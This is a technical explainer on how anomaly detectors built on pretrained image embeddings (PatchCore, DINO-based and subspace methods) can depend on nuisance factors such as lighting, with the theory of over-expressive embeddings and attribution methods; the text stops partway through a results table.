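# Spurious shortcut features in anomaly detection built on pretrained embeddings

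## How embedding-based anomaly detectors work and what a shortcut is

An anomaly detector is a model that learns from normal examples only and scores how unusual each new input is. Manufacturers use these detectors to find scratched, bent or incomplete products in camera images, and medical researchers study them for screening scans. Most current image detectors use a pretrained encoder, a neural network already trained on a large general dataset. The encoder turns an image, or a patch of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The detector then flags images whose embeddings are far from those of normal images.

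An embedding carries information about more than faults. Image sharpness, lighting angle, camera model and printed text can all change it. These are nuisance factors, properties that vary between inputs but have no bearing on whether the item is faulty. A detector relies on a shortcut when its correct decisions depend on a nuisance factor. It may then score well on a test set but fail when the lamp or camera changes.

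### Why inspection learns from normal examples only

Training a classifier to detect defective parts requires labelled photographs of both sound and defective ones. This is hard in manufacturing because production lines turn out few defective parts and nobody can list beforehand every way a part might go wrong. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) calls this the cold-start problem, in which images of normal parts are easy to get but a full specification of the possible defects is costly and complicated. Engineers therefore photograph a few hundred sound parts, build a description of them, and treat anything that differs from it as suspect.

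This approach can detect defects that nobody has photographed, but a training set of sound parts contains no information about which departures from it matter. If every training image was taken under the same lamp, a dimmer lamp and a hairline crack both differ from the training data. This problem also arose in Roth and colleagues' experiments. They left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, because someone would first have to know which alterations leave a part normal.

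### A memory-bank detector, step by step

PatchCore, the detector that Roth and colleagues proposed, is still a standard point of comparison and shows the mechanism clearly. It uses a frozen encoder, meaning a pretrained network whose weights it never changes. The encoder is usually WideResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs into everyday categories. An image passes through four successive blocks of layers, whose outputs range from fine local patterns to abstract content, and PatchCore uses the outputs of the second and third. Roth and colleagues avoid the last block because its output has lost much of the information about where small details are, and because its features are suited to ImageNet classification, which has little overlap with finding scratches on metal.

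A block outputs a grid of vectors, each describing one region of the image. PatchCore averages each vector with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 window, enlarges the coarser grid of the third block to the size of the finer one, and combines the two vectors at each position into one patch embedding. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 784 embeddings, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which builds on PatchCore.

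PatchCore then pools the patch embeddings of all the normal training images into a memory bank. For a typical product with 200 to 300 training images, the bank holds about 200,000 vectors, too many to search quickly. PatchCore therefore builds a smaller bank greedily, repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those already in it until it reaches a chosen size, such as 1% of the original. This aims to minimise the largest distance between any original vector and its nearest neighbour in the smaller bank. Random sampling would tend to lose the rarer kinds of normal patch, and a defect-free part with such a patch would later look anomalous.

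A new image goes through the same encoder, and the detector compares each of its patches with the bank. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, give the core of the anomaly score in one line:

o(x) = max_k min_j ‖φ_k(x) − u_j‖

Here φ_k(x) is the embedding of patch k of image x, and u_j is the j-th entry in the memory bank. The inner minimum is the distance from each patch to the most similar normal patch in the bank. The outer maximum keeps only the largest of these distances, because one scratch is enough to make a product defective, and averaging over 784 patches would dilute its effect almost to nothing.

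The full version of PatchCore multiplies this number by a weight. Write p for the worst patch, m* for its nearest bank entry, and N for the set of bank entries closest to m*:

weight = 1 − exp‖p − m*‖ / Σ exp‖p − m‖, with the sum running over all m in N

The weight moves closer to 1 when the neighbours of m* lie far from p, which means that m*, the best match, is itself a rare kind of normal patch. Roth and colleagues found the weighted score steadier than the unweighted maximum.

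The last step is to set a threshold above which the detector flags an image. Since there are no defective examples to tune on, practitioners usually set aside some defect-free images and base the threshold on their scores, using a value such as the highest score, a high quantile, or the mean plus a few standard deviations. With any of these methods, the threshold depends on the conditions in which those images were taken. If the images were noisy, the threshold is high enough to tolerate similar noise.

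A memory bank offers some protection against nuisance factors, but only over the range of conditions in the training images. If the bank holds patches from bright and dim pictures, a dim test patch has a dim neighbour and the distance between them stays small. Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on photographs of magnetic tiles with varied illumination and measured an AUROC of 97.9%, slightly above the best earlier method. (AUROC is the probability that a random faulty item scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is chance.)

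### The standard benchmark and its measures

Most published results are for MVTec AD, a dataset with fifteen categories: ten objects, such as bottles, screws and toothbrushes, and five textures, such as leather and wood. Each category has a training set of defect-free images and a test set that mixes defect-free and defective ones, with 3,629 training and 1,725 test images in total. Researchers at MVTec, a machine-vision company, made 73 types of defects by hand and outlined each defect pixel by pixel. They took the pictures under tightly controlled lighting, which they deliberately varied for only some of the objects. This control makes methods easier to compare fairly, but it also means that for many categories a detector could rely heavily on the lighting without this showing up in the test results.

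AUROC, the main measure, depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. The F1 score, which requires a threshold, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are defective) and recall (the share of defective items that the detector flags). The false negative rate is one minus recall, or the share of defective items that the detector passes as normal. These missed defects are often the errors that cost a factory money.

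Another measure, AU-PRO, scores how well a detector locates defects. The share of pixels the detector marks is calculated for each separate defective region and then averaged over regions, so a small scratch counts as much as a large stain. AU-PRO is the area under the curve that plots this average against the false positive rate, the share of normal pixels wrongly marked. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (Zhai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of stopping the curve at a false positive rate of 30%, because defects fill under 3% of the test pixels and a map with a higher rate is useless.

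Roth and colleagues report that PatchCore, keeping a quarter of its memory bank, reached an AUROC of 99.1% and made only 42 errors on the 1,725 test images. Keeping 1% of the bank raised the errors to 49. Both counts assume the threshold that gives the best F1 score, but finding that threshold requires the test labels, and a factory has no such labels when it first switches the system on.

### Other detectors on pretrained embeddings

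Many later detectors keep the memory bank and change the encoder. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) uses DINOv2, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on images without labels. It targets the few-shot case, with only one or a handful of normal images. Its image score is the mean of the largest 1% of patch distances, rather than the single largest distance (*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, 2025). Changing the encoder and pipeline can improve detection substantially. *ConceptADapt* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 84.1% for PatchCore and 96.4% for AnomalyDINO on MVTec AD with one normal image per category.

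DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, now fills the same role in much new work. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses its smallest version, with 21 million parameters, for devices with little computing power. On images of battery electrodes, *LIBAD* (2026) replaced DINOv1 with DINOv3 in four detectors that combine several kinds of image. In all four, this reduced the share of normal samples wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. The share fell from 77.8% to 61.6% for one detector and from 75.0% to 59.5% for another. Even the best of these systems would still have flagged more than half of the normal samples, so results on MVTec AD are a poor guide to performance on other data.

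Zhai and colleagues take a different approach with DINOv3, keeping the encoder frozen and training a small extra network to map the embedding of a damaged image to the embedding the same image would have without the damage. The difference between the actual embedding and this estimate, the residual, gives the anomaly score. The method builds on their finding that when they pasted artificial defects of growing size into a normal image, the distance between the original and altered images' embeddings grew with the defect's area, with two quite different encoders. This is good evidence that distance in embedding space carries information about defects, but it doesn't show how much the distance also reflects other differences between images.

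Other families of detectors don't use a stored bank. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues, 2026) describes student–teacher detectors, in which a student network learns to reproduce the features that a frozen pretrained network, the teacher, produces on normal images. The student's output differs from the teacher's on unfamiliar regions, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. Normalizing-flow detectors fit a probability distribution to the features of normal images and score a new image by how unlikely its features are.

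Text-prompted detectors build on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the Internet to place matching images and captions close together. The best-known examples, WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP, compare an image with phrases for an intact and a damaged object, so they can run "zero-shot", without any normal images of the product. *AD-DINOv3* (2025) compared detectors on VisA, another industrial dataset, and reported an AUROC of 79.6% for WinCLIP and 95.4% for AnomalyCLIP, computed over pixels instead of whole images. Such detectors can be slow. *LUMIN* (2026) measured 927 milliseconds per image for AnomalyCLIP, compared with about 75 for detectors built on DINOv3.

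### What counts as a shortcut

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it classified new pictures of the same kind correctly but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

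*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and an input feature that is not relevant to the task. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey also calls this "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early twentieth century. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's involuntary movements. Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 when he could not.

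This definition does not carry over directly to anomaly detection. Every training image is normal, so the label never varies and no nuisance factor can correlate with it. The network in the stars-and-moons example could use position to predict its labels, but PatchCore uses no labels.

A detector can still come to depend on a nuisance factor in two ways. The first is through the distance itself. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models come less from the data than from the design of the model. A classifier trained on labels can learn to filter out fine-grained noise that does not help it. A detector that only measures distances does not learn to do this, so every coordinate of the difference counts towards the score, relevant or not. The second is through the test set, which does have labels. If someone photographed the defective test items on a different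 day or with a different camera from the normal ones, that difference alone will separate the two groups, and the test results will overstate how well the detector finds defects.

A workable definition of a shortcut for anomaly detectors therefore has to refer to decisions rather than training labels. A detector relies on a shortcut when some of its correct detections depend on what a nuisance factor adds to the anomaly score, so that without this addition, and with the threshold unchanged, it would miss the faulty item. Sensitivity is a weaker condition, which a detector meets if its score changes when the nuisance factor changes. Probably every detector in use is sensitive to something. A slightly dimmer lamp may shift all scores a little without changing any decision. It may also shift them enough to cause false alarms, which are a real failure but do not show that the earlier detections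 depended on the lamp. Establishing reliance requires either changing the nuisance factor alone and checking whether the detections change, or breaking the score down into the contributions of its inputs (attribution).

Some papers on industrial inspection use "shortcut learning" for a different problem, which affects detectors that learn to reconstruct normal images or their embeddings and flag whatever they reconstruct badly. Such a model may learn to copy its input, so that it reproduces the defect too and leaves no reconstruction error to reveal it. Li and colleagues call this the feature shortcut problem, and Barusco and colleagues call it identity mapping. Dinomaly, a detector that reconstructs DINOv2 features, counters it by randomly dropping part of the signal and by using a form of attention that is bad at copying local detail, among other measures. Copying also leads to missed defects,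 but it need not involve a nuisance factor. Below, "shortcut" always means reliance on a nuisance factor.

### A worked example

Suppose that the difference between a test embedding and its nearest normal neighbour has one component due to a nuisance factor and another due to a defect. If the two components point in perpendicular directions, Pythagoras' theorem applies:

squared distance = nuisance part + defect part

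If they are not perpendicular, an extra cross term can raise or lower the total. PatchCore uses the distance rather than its square, but squaring does not change the order of the scores, and a threshold of 20 on the squared distance is equivalent to a threshold of about 4.5 on the distance.

Suppose the nuisance part of the score is 16 for every item and the defect part is 9 for a defective item. The engineer sees that sound items score 16 and sets the threshold at 20.

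| Conditions | Nuisance part | Sound item | Defective item | Outcome at threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At set-up | 16 | 16 | 25 | Both decisions correct |
| Cleaner images | 4 | 4 | 13 | Defect missed |
| New lighting | 30 | 30 | 39 | Sound item flagged |

In the second row, the detector misses the defect even though the images have improved. Random noise never repeats exactly, so it adds to the distance between a test image and everything in the bank. With less noise, all the scores drop, and the defect's score no longer clears the threshold that the engineer set when the noise was present. Kauffmann and colleagues observed this pattern when they changed only the method of shrinking the images.

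The example also shows the difference between relying on a nuisance factor and being sensitive to it. The defect part is only 9, so the score cannot reach 20 unless the nuisance factor adds at least 11. The correct detection at set-up therefore relied on a shortcut. A second detector, with the same defect part but a nuisance part of 1 and a threshold of 5, would give a defective item a score of 10. It is sensitive to light, because new lighting that raised the nuisance part to 6 would make it flag sound items as well. But it does not rely on light to detect the defect, because a defective item would still score 9 if the nuisance part vanished.

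In every row of the table, the defective item scores 9 points higher than the sound one, so AUROC stays at 100%, even though the false negative rate at the fixed threshold rises from zero to 100% when the images get cleaner. An engineer who noticed the change could fix this by lowering the threshold for the cleaner images to, say, 8.

No threshold will help if the nuisance part varies between items. Suppose the line has two lamps, one giving a nuisance part of 4 and the other 16. Sound items then score 4 or 16, and defective ones 13 or 25. A defective item under the first lamp scores less than a sound item under the second, and with equal numbers under each lamp AUROC falls to 75%. Now suppose the test set's photographs happen to show all the sound items under the first lamp and all the defective ones under the second. Sound items score 4 and defective ones 25, so AUROC returns to 100%. It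 would be 100% even if the encoder did not respond to the defect, because the lamps alone would give sound items a score of 4 and defective ones 16.

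## Why richer embeddings can hide anomalies: the theory

In the two-lamp example, a single nuisance factor that varied between items lowered AUROC from 100% to 75%. A real embedding has hundreds of coordinates, many of which differ between normal items for reasons unrelated to faults. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) works out what happens to a distance-based detector as the number of irrelevant attributes grows. It calls an embedding over-expressive when it holds more attributes than the task needs, and argues that making encoders ever more expressive must eventually make detection worse.

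They illustrate this with an explorer who sorts stones in a mine from most to least unusual. One stone is the largest, another the hardest, another the softest. Ranking the stones by more properties can reveal more kinds of unusual stones, but each added property makes a very hard stone stand out less.

### The model and the result

In the model, d numbers describe each item. For normal items, these are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, I). Anomalies follow the same distribution except that the first number is shifted by Δ. Putting the shift on the first axis loses no generality, because this cloud of points looks the same from every direction. The detector knows the normal distribution exactly and flags items that are improbable under it. Here that means items far from the centre, so the anomaly score is the squared norm:

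s(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

Only the first term carries information about the anomaly. For a normal item, each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score has mean d and variance 2d. When d is large, the score itself follows a bell curve closely, by the central limit theorem. Now place the threshold y standard deviations above the mean:

threshold = d + y√(2d)

The false positive rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds y, whatever the value of d. For a false positive rate of 5%, y is about 1.645.

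For an anomaly, the shift raises the mean of the score to d + Δ² and its variance to 2d + 4Δ². (The preprint prints this mean as 2d + Δ² where it states the distribution, but the integral that follows uses the correct value.) When d is large, 4Δ² is negligible beside 2d. The anomalous scores then have nearly the same spread as the normal ones and sit Δ²/√(2d) standard deviations higher. The extra share of them above the threshold is roughly this distance times the height of the bell curve at y:

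true positive rate − false positive rate ≈ Δ² / √(2d) × e^(−y²/2) / √(2π) = Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

An anomaly adds Δ² to the score on average, regardless of the number of attributes d, while the score's random variation grows as √(2d). Quadrupling d therefore halves the detector's advantage over random flagging, and the advantage vanishes as d tends to infinity.

Suppose Δ = 4, a large shift, and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. The paper gives no such example, so the figures below come from a separate calculation that compares the exact distribution of the squared norm (a noncentral chi-square) with the large-d formula.

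| Attributes (d) | Spread of normal scores, √(2d) | Anomalies detected, exact | Anomalies detected, large-d formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 98% | Not valid (above 100%) |
| 10 | 4.5 | 79% | 42% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 29% | 17% |
| 768 | 39.2 | 11% | 9% |

The last row uses the embedding length of a base-size vision transformer. The formula is a limit and understates detection at moderate d, but the exact detection rates also fall steeply. By the same calculation, catching 80% of anomalies requires a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations with one attribute and about 10 with 768.

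More training data would not help, because this detector already uses the exact distribution of normal data. Another formula that treats all directions alike would not help either, since it could depend only on the length of x. A detector that used only the first attribute would catch 98% of these anomalies at any d, so the loss comes entirely from not knowing which attribute to check.

### Tests on patients, cars and faces

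Reiss and colleagues first tried the idea on Pima, a small medical dataset that lists eight attributes per patient, including glucose level, insulin, age and number of pregnancies, and records who has diabetes. They treated healthy patients as normal and scored each new patient by the distance to the nearest healthy ones. They started with one attribute and added the others in order of relevance. AUROC rose until the fourth attribute, then fell with each one after it. Some decline was likely because they added the least useful attributes last. The test shows that irrelevant attributes can hurt a nearest-neighbour detector, but it doesn't involve an encoder.

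The image experiments use three datasets. Cars3D contains 17,568 images of car models seen from different elevations and compass angles (azimuth). The Radboud Faces Database (RaFD) has 8,040 photographs of people showing various emotions at various head angles. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits labelled for features such as hair colour. For each attribute, the researchers treated one value as normal, such as one facial expression, and all others as anomalous. They did this for the first three values of each attribute and averaged the results.

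They then scored the same embeddings in two ways, using the same test images for both. The first was an ordinary anomaly score, based on the ten nearest normal training images. The second was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled normal and anomalous images, which weights each coordinate of the embedding by how much it helps. The table gives the AUROC for two pretrained encoders, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels and used without adaptation, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels by the DINO method.

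| Attribute that defines the anomaly | ResNet-18, nearest neighbours | ResNet-18, linear probe | DINO, nearest neighbours | DINO, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D: elevation | 79.5% | 88.6% | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Cars3D: azimuth | 89.2% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Cars3D: car model | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RaFD: head angle | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| RaFD: identity | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
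| RaFD: expression | 57.2% | 82.3% | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | 56.9% | 84.5% | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| CelebA: hair style | 54.4% | 81.6% | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA: beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% | 60.6% | 94.2% |

Both encoders easily separated car models and people by distance alone. For facial expression, distance did little better than chance, although the probe reached 82.3% or 89.2% on the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained information about expression that a weighted sum could extract, but distance mostly failed to reflect it. On CelebA the probe was also imperfect, so part of the problem there may be that the encoders do not capture hair and beards well enough.

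However, the gap between the two columns overstates how much irrelevant attributes hurt detection. The probe trained on labelled anomalies of the same kind as those in the test, which an anomaly detector never has, and almost any method would do better with them. The gap also doesn't show whether the harm comes from many weak irrelevant attributes, as in the theorem, or from a few strong ones. For example, differences in identity alone may be large enough in a face embedding to hide differences in expression.

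A second set of experiments reversed the roles, making one value anomalous and all the others normal. For the unadapted ResNet-18, this only swaps the labels in the probe's task, and the probe's AUROC for elevation was 88.6% both times. The nearest-neighbour AUROC dropped from 79.5% to 58.5%. The embedding held the same information about elevation in both cases, but distance to the normal set was much worse at detecting the anomalous elevation once that set covered many elevations.

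### The no-free-lunch principle

If a detector cannot weight all attributes equally and stay sensitive to each, someone has to choose which attributes it uses. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, argues that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, even though nobody has specified that attribute in advance. He concludes that no single foundation-model embedding suits every anomaly detection task. In his example, the anomalies in a collection of bird photographs are birds with very long beaks, so an ideal embedding would contain only beak length. An engineer who didn't know this would ask for species, pose, background and many other attributes, and variation in those would hide the differences in beak length.

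Prior knowledge is the way around the principle, and Hoshen thinks industrial engineers often have it because they know how their machines fail. For security video, he and a colleague assumed that anomalies would show in the type of object, its speed or a person's pose, and built an embedding from those alone. For boxes of screws, washers and nuts, where an anomaly may be a wrong count of good parts, another design discards the order of the parts and keeps only their overall distribution. He thinks scientific discovery is much harder because nobody knows which attribute the next surprise will involve.

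Reiss and colleagues measured how much such guidance helps when it is right and how much it hurts when it is wrong. They retrained an encoder to classify the values of one chosen attribute among the normal images, then scored by nearest neighbours as before. With the right attribute, AUROC for detecting an unfamiliar car model was 96.8%, compared with 87.9% for the unadapted ResNet-18. When they trained on azimuth instead, it dropped to 67.1%. For identity in the face photographs, training on head angle lowered AUROC from 99.9% to 72.8%. Many ordinary training choices also guide the encoder in this way, though they aren't usually described as guidance. For example, an encoder trained to treat mirror images as the same will not help to find a part mounted the wrong way round.

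The theorem is narrower than the principle. It shows that irrelevant attributes reduce sensitivity when they are independent and equally strong, but not how many such attributes a given encoder has, or that today's encoders have too many for detecting scratches. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that real data follow more complicated distributions, and they only conjecture that the principle also holds there.

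### Real embeddings are not round

In the model, normal data form a perfectly spherical cloud. But real embeddings vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and their coordinates are correlated. These differences can make the dilution worse or better, depending on how the detector measures distance.

Suppose that 99 of 100 independent attributes have a standard deviation of 1 and the last, say overall brightness, has a standard deviation of 10. An anomaly that shifts one of the 99 by 4 still adds 16 to the average squared norm. But the standard deviation of the normal samples' scores rises from about 14, when all the attributes were equally strong, to √(2 × (10⁴ + 99)), or about 142, which makes the anomaly almost undetectable. By this calculation, one strong nuisance factor does far more harm than 99 weak ones, so the number of dimensions in an embedding is a poor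 measure of the risk.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It rotates the data to their principal axes, the uncorrelated directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), and divides each squared coordinate by its variance λ_i among normal items:

M(x)² = Σ z_i² / λ_i

Here z_i is the position of x along axis i, measured from the mean. In the example, this brings the spread back to 14. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested the correction on MVTec AD, using one embedding per image from EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. With features from its seventh level, plain distance to the mean of the normal images gave an AUROC of 82.9%. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation gave 85.1%, and the full Mahalanobis distance gave 96.7%. All three measures used the same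 embedding, so a good part of the error that a rich embedding seems to cause came from measuring distance badly in it.

They also found that the directions in which normal images vary least were more useful than the rest. Keeping only the directions that held the last 1% of the variance among normal images gave an AUROC of 96.1%, while dropping them lowered it to 93.4%. Even the 16 or so lowest-variance directions, out of 272, reached 89.6% by themselves. The theorem measures Δ in standard deviations, so a modest change in a direction where normal items barely vary produces a very large Δ. This is probably the main reason detection works as well as it does in high-dimensional embeddings.

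*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports a similar pattern in a supervised classifier. In a network trained to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, the first nine principal directions were enough for 94.1% classification accuracy, while the remaining 503 gave only 20.5%. Yet images from outside the dataset and deliberately manipulated images varied more than ordinary ones even in those 503 directions.

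Rescaling can make the detection threshold unreliable, because the detector must estimate all those variances from a few hundred images. Rippel and colleagues set thresholds from the fitted distribution, aiming for 0.3% false positives. On the test set, the smallest EfficientNet produced 13.5% false positives. The larger B4, with its richer embedding, ranked the images better but produced 44.7%.

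Newer detectors apply the same idea to patches. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, take patch embeddings from a frozen DINOv2 encoder and use PCA to find the directions that hold 99% of the variation among normal patches. They ignore movement within those directions and score only the squared residual outside them:

S(x) = ‖(x − μ) − CCᵀ(x − μ)‖²

Here μ is the mean normal patch and the columns of C are the retained directions. With one normal image per category, this method reached an AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA, compared with 96.6% and 87.4% for AnomalyDINO's memory bank. Lendering and colleagues argue from their results that anomalies appear mainly in the residual, partly because AUROC fell to 45.6% when they retained 100% of the variation. That drop proves little, since retaining everything leaves almost no residual to score. The good results at 95%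 to 99% retained variation are better evidence.

They also let the user choose what counts as normal variation. They add 30 rotated copies of each normal image, so that rotation becomes part of normal variation and largely drops out of the score. They don't do this for transistors, where orientation matters. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) refines the approach by grouping similar patches and fitting a separate set of directions to each group, assuming that patches within a group vary in only a few ways.

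The largest encoders mostly detect anomalies well, which suggests that richer encoders have not yet passed the point where detection gets worse. Lendering and colleagues got better results with each larger version of DINOv2 on both datasets, although DINOv3 did slightly worse than DINOv2 in their setting. Rippel and colleagues found that performance rose from 92.5% to 96.9% across eight sizes of EfficientNet, then dipped to 96.3% for the largest, a drop within the margin of error. However, a bigger network may represent useful attributes more cleanly without holding more irrelevant ones. Still, the claim that greater expressivity eventually hurts detection has little support in the range of encoders that people use for inspection.

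### Patches and the size of a defect

The theorem and the face experiments use one embedding per image, but PatchCore and its successors score individual patches. With patch scoring, a small scratch keeps its full effect on the score instead of being averaged away, so the theorem's Δ is much larger.

Taking the maximum over patches causes a different kind of dilution, because each normal patch adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep false alarms at 5% per image with 784 independent patches, each patch can exceed the threshold only about once in 15,000 times. Even with a single attribute per patch, a shift of four standard deviations in one patch would then be caught only about half the time, compared with 98% if that patch were tested alone. This is also a calculation from the model, and the real penalty is smaller because neighbouring patches resemble one another. Averaging the highest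 few patch scores reduces the influence of one outlying patch. On MVTec AD, Zhai and colleagues found that this raised AUROC slightly, from 94.8% for the single highest patch to 96.1% for the top ten.

They found that embedding distance grows with the area of a pasted-in defect, both with DINOv2 and with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. This does not contradict the theorem, because they compared each image with a damaged copy of itself. The lighting, camera and background were the same, so all the irrelevant attributes cancelled out. The experiment shows that larger defects produce a larger shift (Δ in the model), but it does not show how that shift compares with the ordinary differences between two defect-free items.

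A production line has no undamaged copy of the item to compare with. Zhai and colleagues' detector, FoundAD, instead compares the item's embedding with an estimate of its undamaged embedding. Where that estimate is good, much of the item's harmless variation should cancel in the residual. Performance depended heavily on the encoder. With one normal image per category, AUROC on MVTec AD was 96.1% with DINOv3, 87.8% with SigLIP, 79.0% with CLIP and 73.1% with WideResNet. The failures Zhai and colleagues show include candles whose exposure varied so much that the defect was nearly indistinguishable from its surroundings, and circuit boards where the detector marked unfamiliar stains on the platform underneath.

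Only the part of the over-expressivity argument about distance holds up. A score that counts every difference becomes less sensitive to the one that matters, and how much less depends on how strongly the irrelevant attributes vary among normal items. The number of coordinates and the size of the encoder are poor predictors of this loss.

### Dilution and reliance

The theorem describes dilution by irrelevant attributes, which is not yet a shortcut. These attributes vary in the same way among normal and anomalous items, so they add the same noise to both groups. The detector misses defects and AUROC falls towards 50%, which an engineer with a representative test set will notice.

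Reliance on one irrelevant attribute can raise the test result instead. In the model with 100 attributes, a shift of 4 led to 29% detection. Suppose the defective test items were photographed under a different lamp, which moved them by 8 along an irrelevant attribute. Their average squared norm now rises by 16 for the defect and 64 for the lamp, and the same exact calculation shows that the detector flags more than 99% of them. It would also flag about 98% of sound items photographed under that lamp, but this test set contains none. Under the old lamp, it still detects only 29% of defective items.

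Rescaling directions by their variance, which helps against dilution, can make this second problem worse. If every normal training image was lit by the same lamp, the direction that encodes the lamp has almost no variance, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies any change along it, just as it magnifies a defect. Suppose the lamp's brightness had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training images. A change of 0.4, too small to matter much in Euclidean distance, would then count as four standard deviations, the same as the defect in the worked example, and the detector could not learn to tell the two apart from the training images.

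## What explanation methods reveal about anomaly scores

Attribution is useful when engineers don't yet know what might be inflating a test result. If they already suspect a lamp, they can change it and test again. Attribution divides the anomaly score among the image's pixels and displays the result as a heatmap that highlights the pixels that contributed most. If the heatmap highlights a printed label but not a scratch on the product, the label is worth investigating.

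### Sharing a distance among images and pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a model's output, one layer at a time, dividing the amount each unit has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. These shares are called relevance, and ideally the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original output. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes LRP as essentially a linear approximation of each computation around a reference input. A heatmap of relevance is therefore also an approximation and can misrepresent the model.

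A simpler method would use the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, point out that this works badly for distances. The gradient of a distance has the same length however far away the item is, and it vanishes midway between two groups of normal examples, where an item may be very anomalous. The gradient also doesn't show how much each pixel contributes to the score, which is what an engineer wants to know.

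Their own method treats an anomaly score as a minimum over distances to the normal examples, because an item is anomalous only if it differs from all of them. They rewrote the one-class support vector machine, an older detector that draws a boundary around normal data, as a layer that computes distances followed by a layer that takes their soft minimum. LRP can then run through both layers without retraining.

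D2Neighbors, a detector that Kauffmann and colleagues built for their 2024 study, already has this form. It uses no encoder and compares raw pixels:

o(x) = −(1/γ) log[(1/N) Σ_j exp(−γ d_j)], where d_j = ‖x − u_j‖²

Here u_j is the j-th of N normal training images. The larger γ is, the closer the score comes to the smallest distance. They set γ so that each score draws on roughly a quarter of the training images. The first backward step shares the score among the training images, with the nearest ones taking most of it:

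R_j = o(x) × exp(−γ d_j) / Σ_i exp(−γ d_i)

The second step divides each image's share among the pixels, in proportion to their squared differences:

R_p = Σ_j R_j × (x_p − u_jp)² / d_j

In practice a tiny constant added to d_j prevents division by zero when the test image is identical to a training image.

Suppose an image has three pixels. Their squared differences from training image A are 1, 0 and 3, and their squared differences from training image B are 4, 2 and 0. The squared distances to A and B are then 4 and 6, and with γ = 1 the score is about 4.57. The first step assigns 4.02 of this score to A and 0.54 to B. The second step splits A's share in the ratio 1:0:3 and B's in the ratio 4:2:0, so the three pixels receive 1.37, 0.18 and 3.02, which again add up to 4.57.

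### The first study of anomaly detectors

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier study of the effect in unsupervised models. They compared three types of detector. Kernel density estimation (KDE) takes a soft minimum over squared pixel distances, much like D2Neighbors. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an image, then scores it by the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The deep one-class detector scores an image by the squared length of its embedding, after a linear step that centres and rescales the normal data.

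The researchers used MVTec AD, which has hand-drawn defect outlines, and MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial alterations such as fog, stripes or a dotted line. Both datasets show where each anomaly is. The deep detector used a pretrained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, for MVTec AD and a network trained on handwritten letters for MNIST-C, so only the VGG-16 results concern a general pretrained encoder. Even the VGG-16 detector was not purely a model of normal data, because the researchers tuned its rescaling step on a validation set that included some anomalies.

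For each category, they compared how well the detector found anomalies with how well its heatmaps matched the true location:

Clever Hans score = AUROC − cosine similarity between heatmap and defect mask

The cosine similarity is 100% when the heatmap is proportional to the mask and 0% when the two do not overlap, so the score can range from −100 to 100. The table gives the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec AD. The last column is the AUROC minus the Clever Hans score.

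| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Match between heatmap and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Wood | 94.7% | 62.6 | 32.1% |
| KDE | Grid | 71.7% | 61.4 | 10.3% |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4% | 53.7 | 7.7% |
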